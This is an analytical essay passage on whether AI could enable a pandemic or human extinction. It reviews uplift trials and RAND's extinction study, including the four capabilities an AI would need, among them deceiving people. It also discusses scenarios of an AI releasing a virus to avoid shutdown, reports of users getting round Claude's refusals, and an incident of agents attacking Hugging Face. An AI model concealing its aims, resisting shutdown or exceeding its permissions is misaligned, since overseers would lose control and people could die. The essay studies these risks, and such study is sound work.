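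The models are also well out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 do better on the same kind of question. Bad advice may therefore explain some of the novices' failures, which are popularly attributed to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes only with practice and that no text can convey. If so, newer models may already have reduced the problem. Only another laboratory trial could show whether better advice helps more novices succeed, and by how much.

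Some biosecurity researchers think that the need for tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier to biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest path requires only foundational skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

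That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the frequent errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in newer models. One likely explanation is that different kinds of people were asking the questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while novices may not notice that anything is missing. If so, Brent and McKelvey showed what a model can explain to someone who knows the subject, but not that a beginner could use the explanation.

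Developers' tests of later models also suggest that trained people benefit most. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it reported that biology experts had tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the next version, Mythos 5.1. They gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

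As a precaution, Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with only basic technical training with known weapons, though it says it cannot be sure. The company concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The model had few novel ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Users who knew how to challenge its advice corrected its errors more often than other users, which fits the explanation for the novices' difficulties in Cambridge.

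These are a company's findings about its own product, and they are based on tests with few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests. Anthropic's earlier trial with Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had a similar result. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on that model's safety document, no participant produced a plan that expert graders thought was credibly executable and had also benefited a lot from the AI.

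Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, sees the more immediate danger in organisations that already have laboratories and scientists. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, quotes her as saying that AI amplifies their expertise but does not remove the need for it. Experts cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* (2026) agree that AI cannot yet let ordinary people easily make biological weapons, because this still takes skill, as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars.

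The first premise is therefore fairly plausible for trained people and uncertain for novices. None of these tests settles whether an AI system could make a pathogen for its own purposes. It wouldn't need to teach a novice if it could direct automated equipment or hire competent people who didn't know what they were working on.

### Who would want a pandemic

Very few people want to kill everybody. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh expects groups willing to cause a global catastrophe or extinction to be rare, though he mentions Aum Shinrikyo as a notable group with near-apocalyptic beliefs. Even Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members, so strictly speaking it did not want extinction.

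Rare motives can still matter if enough people have the means. Suppose one person in a million would release a pandemic pathogen if they could make one. Among the 30,000 capable people in the estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, the expected number who would do so is 0.03, so there is probably no one, but among three million it rises to three. Jha argues this more loosely by asking how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people now work on these things.

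The weak point is the assumption that people who gain the ability through AI would be as competent and as likely to misuse it as those who have it now. Years of training probably make a virologist better at the work, and they may also put off people who are impulsive or violent. If AI made that training unnecessary, the newcomers might be less skilled in the laboratory and more likely to intend harm.

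There is evidence that people use AI for dangerous biology, but the known cases don't establish that any of them wanted a pandemic. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found five cases of researchers outside the United States using its Claude chatbot for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Digi24 reports that some had found ways round Claude's restrictions after it first refused them, and that in one case the researchers were planning changes that might help an animal virus to spread among mammals. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for future pandemics. In India, police investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others had allegedly used chatbots to learn about a deadly toxin. It's unclear whether the chatbots helped, and a toxin does not spread from person to person.

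States have more resources than terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century. But a government has a strong reason not to release a highly contagious disease, since its own people would catch it too. This may be why Jha worries more about a state losing control of such a weapon than about a state attacking with one.

There is much less evidence about what an AI system would want. Homeland Security News Wire states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change with superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival, even if it hated no one, because most goals, pursued far enough, would use up things people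 need, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere.

The reviewer for *The Argument* accepts that such a system could kill everyone but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend a necessary assumption, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent system that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. *The Spectator*'s reviewer, in *The end is nigh*, also calls their argument underdeveloped, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they use parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. That complaint is fair when applied to their claim that AI would want to kill people, but less fair when applied to the story about Sable, which they use to illustrate how such a system could do it. But AI in Context, which retold the story in a 40-minute video, notes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds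 It, Everyone Dies* that Sable has several abilities that today's most powerful models lack.

An AI would also need a more specific motive to cause a pandemic than the one in the book's general argument. A system that used up the oxygen might kill people as a side effect, but one that released a designed virus would be attacking them, perhaps to prevent them from switching it off or, as in Sable's case, to make them depend on it.

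The second premise is easiest to accept in the accident version, because an accident requires only a lapse in containment, not a motive. But an accident is also the least likely of the three to end in extinction.

### Whether defences would fail

Hendrycks and colleagues think bioterrorism favours the attacker, because a contagious disease can spread around the world before anyone mounts an effective defence. They cite the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of being identified. Lockdowns caused a global recession but did not prevent millions of deaths.

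COVID-19 is good evidence that defences can fail to contain a disease, but extinction requires a much more complete failure. Most people survived COVID-19, and vaccines and ordinary caution saved many who would otherwise have died. Defences would have to fail in many places to allow mass death, and everywhere to allow extinction, including on remote islands and for people who isolate at home in the first week and stay there.

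Some defences don't require a vaccine or even knowledge of which pathogen is spreading. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense*, a 2025 study from the US research organisation RAND, examines three of them: respirators, air cleaning and broad detection networks. It considers a pathogen that spreads fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people. A good respirator would help against the first if people had one in time. People would struggle to know when to put it on against the second. The third would be harder still to defend against, because people would also have to protect their food.

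A disease could also cause many of its deaths indirectly. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario from earlier research, in which one or more pathogens disrupt food, water, power and policing. People who never caught the disease might then die of hunger or violence. Respirators would help here mainly by keeping essential workers on the job.

Other RAND researchers set out nine strategies and judged the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons potentially catastrophic but manageable, provided that governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports RAND's warning that no single safeguard is enough, and lists layers that include restricting access to AI models, screening materials, detecting misuse and responding to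 attacks. Because an attacker would have to get past every layer, any one of them could fail occasionally without disaster.

But "manageable" depends on work that, in large part, still has to be done. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of RAND exercises about government preparedness for advanced AI. It proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, among other capabilities, which suggests that governments don't yet have enough of either.

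AI can help the defenders too. The former health official who spoke to Axios thinks AI and biotechnology give the world a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020. That is encouraging if the attacker is a person, since a government working with the leading AI companies should usually have better models than a terrorist, but much less so if the attacker is the AI. In the story about Sable, for example, people ask copies of the system that made the disease to help them cure it.

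### How many people would survive

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the claim that AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he gives their hypothesis: nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

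Vermeer opens his article with the 2023 statement, which he misdates to 2024, and remarks that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. He then describes how his team examined ways AI might exploit nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. The two dangers that the signatories had listed alongside AI thus became possible means for AI to cause extinction. Vermeer does not claim that the signatories meant this, and known threats are a sensible place to start. But within a few paragraphs he moves from pandemics as an analogy to pandemics as a mechanism without telling the reader.

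Vermeer's team found nuclear war the least plausible route to extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the team expects that some people would survive. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports that mass production of much more potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, although the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

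Pathogens were harder to judge. Vermeer starts with a simple sum. Suppose a disease infects all eight billion people and kills 99.99 percent of them. One person in ten thousand survives:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of the world's population. Even that assumes everyone catches it. If just one percent of people avoided infection, 80 million would survive however lethal the disease was.

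RAND's researchers still called pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because they thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly 100 percent of the people infected, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. If everyone caught a disease that killed 99.99 percent of those infected, about 800,000 people would survive. A second disease as deadly would leave about 80, if everyone caught it too and surviving the first gave no advantage against it. In practice, though, the people most likely to escape one outbreak, such as those in remote places, would also be likely to escape the other.

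The main obstacle Vermeer identifies is that communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, so AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The researchers could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. In the scenario they found plausible, disease kills most people, but somebody or something has to kill the survivors.

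They concluded that an AI system would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

- It would have to have extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing.
- It would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

They think the attempt would fail without all four capabilities. The last is a particular problem in a pandemic, because a disease that kills the engineers also shuts down the power stations and data centres. The AI would need robots, or some other way to run its own infrastructure, before it lost the people who run it now. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

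He says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, so on this analysis a laboratory leak could cause a terrible pandemic but would not end the species. A terrorist group would have the same difficulty with isolated survivors and would have to stay alive long enough to find them. Hendrycks and colleagues write of an engineered pandemic that kills "millions, perhaps billions", which is short of everyone, though they also call it a possible existential threat. Of the three versions, an AI system that did not need people is the most likely to be able to continue after the outbreak, but there is also the least evidence for it.

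Past pandemics give little support to the idea that disease alone could kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's people. The diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population, but some people survived. He knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

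Engineered pathogens might be more dangerous than anything in that record, but experts disagree about how much more. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", with the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. They differ partly because Ord was estimating existential risk, which is broader than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease may be most plausible as a cause of extinction in combination with other factors. The Sociable quotes RAND's researchers making a similar suggestion, that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99 percent lethal if somebody also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

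### Routes that nobody has listed

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It argues that the researchers were trying to predict the actions of something much smarter than they are, and that such an AI might well do something else.

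This is logically correct, because RAND's hypothesis covered every scenario that anyone could describe, and examining three of them could refute it but not establish it. The researchers called their greenhouse gas scenario a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, so their results were less comforting than Vermeer's article may make them sound.

One reader of the objection replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that anyone who thinks the list is incomplete should name another strategy. That is a reasonable request, but failing to meet it proves little, since a general in 1800 could not have listed the weapons of 1945. Still, a claim about methods that nobody can describe is very hard to test, and the Observatory admits that calculations would do little to prove or disprove such scenarios.

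The Observatory's other objection bears more directly on pandemics. RAND's researchers asked how AI could kill everyone, but a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01 percent of the population was enough to gain control of the rest. An AI system that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

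The comparison is incomplete because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI system would need something equivalent to turn fear into control. Most of the Dutch also survived the occupation, so losing control doesn't necessarily mean dying. Still, the objection shows a gap in RAND's calculation about survivors. If an AI system used a disease to frighten people into obedience, or to make them dependent on it for a cure as Sable does, the disease could leave billions alive and still be the first step towards extinction.

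## Which use do the main public statements make?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company executives have issued public statements about AI risk. Many more people have seen these statements, or news reports about them, than will ever read RAND's calculations about survivors. Seven of the best known, issued from March 2023 to September 2026, use disease in very different ways or not at all.

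### Two questions

The first question, as in the earlier test, is whether a statement would lose any of its content if biologists proved that no AI system could make a pathogen or help anyone else make one. If it would, the statement uses pandemics as a mechanism; otherwise, it uses them as an analogy. Readers should check that the statement mentions disease before they apply the test, because a statement that doesn't would also lose nothing but makes neither use.

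A statement can use pandemics as an analogy or as a mechanism, whether it is about extinction or a lesser catastrophe. The 2023 statement is about extinction but uses pandemics only as an analogy. An invented example of a statement that describes a mechanism without claiming extinction is "AI could help terrorists start an outbreak worse than COVID-19."

Two readers might still disagree unless they settle a few points first:

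- Content is what the words assert, not how worried they leave the reader. The biologists' proof would rule out one way for AI to cause extinction, so it would probably lower people's estimates of the risk. But the 2023 statement contains no estimate, so it would lose nothing.
- A mention counts only if it names a pandemic, a pathogen or a biological attack. "National security risks" might include biological weapons, but readers would be guessing.
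- Saying that extinction is possible counts as claiming extinction. Otherwise hardly any statement would qualify.
- An introduction by the organisers counts, but readers should record it separately, because the signatories put their names to the statement itself.
- What the authors said elsewhere doesn't count. Dan Hendrycks named bioweapons in an email to CBS, but not in the 2023 sentence.

### The seven statements

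The earliest statement is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Center for AI Safety published its statement two months later.

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that nobody developing or using AI may cross. A month later, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

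The other three come from people who work at AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs issued "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time to slow down had come.

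| Date | Statement | Relevant words | Use of pandemics | Severity claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | "profound risks to society and humanity" | Neither, but a footnote compares AI with pathogen research | Unclear |
| May 2023 | The 2023 statement | "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | Analogy | Extinction |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | "escalate risks such as engineered pandemics" | Mechanism, as one of six harms | Grave harm, not extinction |
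| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | "even potential human extinction" | Neither | Extinction, in the introduction only |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | "casualties potentially in the millions or more" | Mechanism, for one of five kinds of risk | Mass death from biological attacks, extinction mainly by other routes |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | "that outcome is not guaranteed" | Neither | Unspecified |
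| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | "misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism" | Mechanism, as one item in a list | "Catastrophic damage" |

In the two columns on the right, three of the statements present AI as a possible cause of biological disaster and three raise the possibility of extinction, but only Amodei's January essay does both. Even there, he expects deaths from a biological attack to number in the millions, and he mostly has other causes in mind when he writes about the end of humanity. People who conclude from these statements that experts expect an AI-made virus to kill everyone have usually combined two separate claims.

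### Pandemics in a list

The Center for AI Safety's statement and the Global Call for AI Red Lines use almost the same phrase about pandemics but with different meanings, which a reader skimming them could easily miss. The Center's statement refers to "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics", where "other" separates pandemics from the risk from AI. The Global Call says that AI could "escalate risks such as engineered pandemics", which makes AI a contributor to them.

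The biologists' proof would remove one of the six harms in the Global Call, leaving widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (including children), security concerns, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. AI could still escalate a pandemic that someone else had engineered, for example by spreading false advice about it, but that isn't the natural reading of the Global Call's sentence.

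The campaigners' argument doesn't depend on the pandemic item, however. They also warn that people will find it increasingly difficult to keep meaningful control of AI, and they would still have plenty of reasons to want international limits. A mechanism label therefore shows that a statement's writers think AI could contribute to a pandemic, but not that their case depends on it. None of the seven statements depends entirely on that risk, as a petition asking only that AI models refuse dangerous questions about viruses would.

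The campaigners name engineered pandemics first in the call, and again in their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), but they don't say who would start one. The wording covers both a terrorist using a chatbot and an AI system acting on its own. That vagueness may have helped to attract signatories, as it did in 2023, although governments would need quite different rules for the two cases.

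Most of the listed harms, such as mass unemployment, wouldn't end the species. Some signatories go further in their own comments on the campaign's website. The computer scientist Stuart Russell urges world powers to make sure that the development of highly capable AI is not the last event in human history. Another signatory warns of engineered pandemics and "epistemic chaos", in which nobody can tell what is true. The call includes a claim about extinction only if these comments count as part of it.

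### Statements without a pandemic

The March 2023 letter is harder to classify than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's copy argues that society has "hit pause on other technologies" that could have catastrophic effects, and can do the same with AI. A footnote gives human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children), eugenics and *gain-of-function research* as examples. Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, such as making a flu virus spread more easily between mammals.

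The letter compares AI with research that could start a pandemic, not with a pandemic. The biologists' proof wouldn't affect this comparison, because scientists do gain-of-function experiments without any help from AI. The comparison works like an analogy, but it is used to claim a precedent for stopping, and the letter doesn't discuss how AI disasters resemble outbreaks, so strictly speaking the letter falls just outside the analogy use.

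This comparison suits a letter that asks for a pause better than a pandemic would have, since people can suspend research but not an outbreak. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and it lifted the pause three years later. The precedent is sobering because the pause did not bind laboratories in other countries or those that could find money elsewhere, and six months without training large AI models would have required much wider agreement.

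Readers could also disagree about how severe a catastrophe the letter describes. It warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. Replacement might mean extinction, or that AI systems end up with the jobs and the power while people live on.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* names no disease, so it uses pandemics neither as an analogy nor as a mechanism. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes it as building on the Center's 2023 statement. Its organisers borrowed that statement's format, with a short text to sign, a paragraph of context and the aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many people agree, but they left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

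The statement demanding a prohibition probably omits the comparison with pandemics because the demand already conveys how seriously governments should take the risk. The 2023 signatories asked for nothing specific, so they conveyed this by ranking the risk alongside pandemics.

Extinction appears only in the introduction to the October statement, as the last and worst in a range of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. The organisers say superintelligence "has raised" these concerns, which is a little weaker than endorsing them. In their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, extinction again comes at the end of a list.

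People could sign this statement for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatories, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Stephen Fry, Geoffrey Hinton and eight Nobel laureates. Some of them probably fear extinction, as Hinton does. But a trade unionist could sign because of jobs, and a bishop because of human dignity, without believing that AI could kill everyone, so it would be a mistake to assume that all the signatories believe this.

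The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" used much milder language. They begin with the hope that AI will create a dramatically better future, and add that "that outcome is not guaranteed". They want the option to slow down because leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. This reason does not involve disease, and it would apply whether the eventual danger were a virus, a cyberattack or a takeover.

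Zvi Mowshowitz read the letter less mildly. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he counted 1,224 signatories, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, and wrote that it raised his hope that "we will manage to not die". Many of the signatories may well share his fear, but under the rules above it doesn't count as a claim they made.

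### Amodei's two essays

Some texts use pandemics as both an analogy and a mechanism, so it makes sense to label each mention separately. In Matt Shumer's essay, for example, the biologists' proof would remove the worry about biological weapons but would not affect the comparison with COVID-19.

Amodei's January essay mainly compares AI to a country rather than a pandemic. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists five things that should worry a national security adviser: the country's own intentions, its use by terrorists, its use by someone who wants to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. He discusses biological weapons as part of the risk from terrorists.

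Amodei's argument there relies on the claim that people trained as virologists rarely want to kill. The few exceptions are famous, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. Amodei fears that AI could give a "disturbed loner" a virologist's ability by guiding him through the work for weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

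He reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That is higher than the best estimate from the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. However, the trial's wide margin of error includes a doubling, and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Amodei also raises the objection he considers strongest, that people who could use AI to make a bioweapon might not do so. They might catch the disease themselves, they would struggle to aim it at anyone in particular, and most disturbed people lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible. But he thinks this is flimsy protection, because terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers can be very patient and a single successful attack would be enough.

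The passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduced on 26 January is clearly a mechanism use, but it is clearly not about extinction, since it ends with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

When Amodei writes in the essay that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", he is comparing it with other ways for individuals and small groups to cause destruction, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In the next chapter, he writes that people should probably worry substantially more about the use of AI to seize power.

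Amodei comes closest to connecting biology with extinction in a passage on *mirror life*, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. He writes that existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror life, so it could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. An AI much more capable than any that existed in January 2026 might help someone create it sooner. He calls this an obscure risk and says there is substantial scientific uncertainty about it.

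Mirror life is also a borderline case of a pandemic. In Amodei's version, it crowds out the living things that people depend on, so it could harm people without infecting them. But the scientists whose 2024 warning he cites also feared that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences and infect people, which would make it an exceptionally severe pandemic.

Elsewhere in the essay, human extinction doesn't involve biology. Amodei imagines an AI system that decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, one that believes it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players, and one that develops something like a psychotic personality. He doesn't say how these systems would kill people. When he asks how the country of geniuses might dominate the world, he mentions superior weapons, cyber operations, influence operations and manufacturing. A designed virus would presumably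 be one of those weapons, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

Amodei also rejects the view that such an outcome is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's central message as "yes this might kill everyone", followed by a warning not to take that too seriously or say it too plainly. The summary is unkind, but it is right about the severity, since Amodei does treat extinction as a real possibility, which is all this test requires.

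By September, biology had become a minor part of Amodei's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he mentions bioterrorism once in his opening list of risks, in the same item as cyberattacks. He then gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has become much better at helping to build its successors. The other is an incident in July when, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

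After the biologists' proof, he would have to delete only the word "bioterrorism", and both reasons would still stand. Counting this mention as a mechanism use is slightly generous, because bioterrorism need not involve a pandemic. The anthrax in the 2001 letters killed people exposed to it but did not spread from person to person.

Amodei may still have been worried about biology in September. In January he was surveying the dangers, whereas in September he was arguing for a slowdown, which is not the obvious response to bioterrorism. His January remedies for bioterrorism were much more specific. He wanted companies to use *classifiers*, programs that detect and block output related to bioweapons, even though they made up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He also supported compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, citing an MIT study in which 36 of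 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

None of that would do much to stop a swarm of disobedient agents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to use the extra time to run their operations better, align their models with human values, understand what happens inside the models and test them more thoroughly. These measures are mainly meant to keep AI under control, although better testing might also catch models that are too helpful to terrorists.

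His view of diplomacy also seems to have shifted. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought biological weapons might be a narrow exception, since even dictators don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. In September he proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on the pace of AI itself. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) again mentions misusing AI to build a biological weapon, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control, as a danger that depends on how carefully developers work.

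### Has the use changed since 2023?

The table seems to show a shift from comparing AI with pandemics to fearing that AI will cause one. In 2023, one statement used pandemics as an analogy and another came close. None of the five later statements ranks AI beside pandemics, and all three uses of pandemics as a mechanism date from September 2025 or later.

Seven statements can't support that conclusion. Suppose that the date made no difference to whether a statement used a pandemic as a mechanism. Three of the seven do, and the chance that all three would fall among the five later ones is

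(5 × 4 × 3) / (7 × 6 × 5) = 60 / 210 ≈ 0.29

A pattern this neat would therefore occur by chance nearly three times in ten. The calculation also makes the trend look stronger than it is, because it treats the statements as independent. Amodei wrote two of the three statements with a mechanism, and the Future of Life Institute organised two of those with neither use. The sample also has no statements between May 2023 and September 2025, so it can't show when any change happened.

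Another problem is that the 2023 statement has 22 words and Amodei's January essay has roughly 20,000. The essay has enough space to explain how a catastrophe might happen, and Amodei would probably have explained this in 2023 too if he had had the same space.

The choice of statements affects the result even more. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces two posts from 9 September 2026 that are not in the table. In one, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. In the other, Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Both posts concern extinction, and neither mentions a disease. Adding them to the sample would raise the chance of getting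 the same pattern by luck from 29 to about 42 percent.

Coxon's post had 170 million views when Smith reproduced it, so it is hard to exclude as too obscure. It is the only resignation announcement among the statements, but Amodei's essays also have a single author. A better study would decide in advance which statements to include, for instance all those with more than a certain number of signatories or views, and would have two people label each one without seeing its date.

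There is also direct evidence that people did not simply change their minds. Amodei recalls that Anthropic started talking about biological risks from AI models in 2023, the year he signed a statement that used pandemics only as an analogy. Hendrycks named bioweapons as a route to disaster within a day of publishing that statement. The same people therefore held the views behind both uses from the start. The analogy was still in use in 2026, when Shumer's comparison with February 2020 reached tens of millions of people.

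## How reporters and critics supplied the missing mechanism

Most people who heard of the 2023 statement probably heard of it from the news, and reporters often changed it. Many turned a claim about priorities into a claim that AI is as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war. Some also explained how AI might cause extinction, which the signatories had not done, and a few of those explanations involved a man-made disease. Critics then argued with these versions at least as much as with the original statement.

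### From equal priority to equal danger

Of sixteen headlines that news organisations in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia ran that week, six compared the sizes of the dangers. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* is typical, and TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* is the bluntest. The *Financial Times* used "rivals", in Criddle's *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals 'pandemics and nuclear war'* (2023). Eight headlines mentioned extinction without comparing it to anything. Only two, Vincent's for the ABC and SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity, risk should be 'global priority'*, kept the idea of a priority, and both were Australian. The sixteen are not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

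Several articles made the comparison in the text, whether or not the headline did. Roose used "on a par with" in the first sentence, under a headline that mentioned only extinction. Bove (2023) made the comparison in both the headline and the text of *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, writing in *Fortune* that AI threatened humanity's survival "on par with" nuclear warfare and global pandemics. USA Today's *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* made the strongest claim, that the risk of AI "killing off humankind" could be as high as the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic like COVID-19.

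The signatories never claimed that a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed well under one percent of the world's people, could cause human extinction. Taken literally, the *USA Today* version implies that there is hardly any risk, because AI would be no more likely to end the species than another COVID-19. Readers presumably took it to mean that AI is extremely dangerous.

The wording could also change when one newsroom reused another's copy. Reuters' *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* (2023) reported that the signatories had urged policymakers to "equate at par" the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. That is stronger than the original but still a recommendation. SBS, whose summary closely follows the Reuters text, turned the recommendation into a statement of fact. Under its careful headline, it described the risk from AI as one the signatories "say is the same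 as" the other risks.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This replaced the statement's claim about priority with a claim about size, and left out pandemics. Two news headlines did the same: Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* and The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), a reprint from the *Washington Post*. The similarity could be a coincidence, since headlines have to be short, "on par with" is shorter than "should be a priority alongside", and nuclear war makes a more dramatic headline than pandemics. Still, a reporter who opened the press release would have read the claim about size before the claim about priority.

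Supporters read the sentence the same way. Commenters on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the launch-day post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed why the statement omitted climate change. One thought the omission was good tactics because many people would be unwilling to put AI "on par with climate". Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement, also thought he was endorsing a claim that the risks were similar. Blaming the press for this reading would be unfair, since the organisers, their supporters and at least one signatory shared it.

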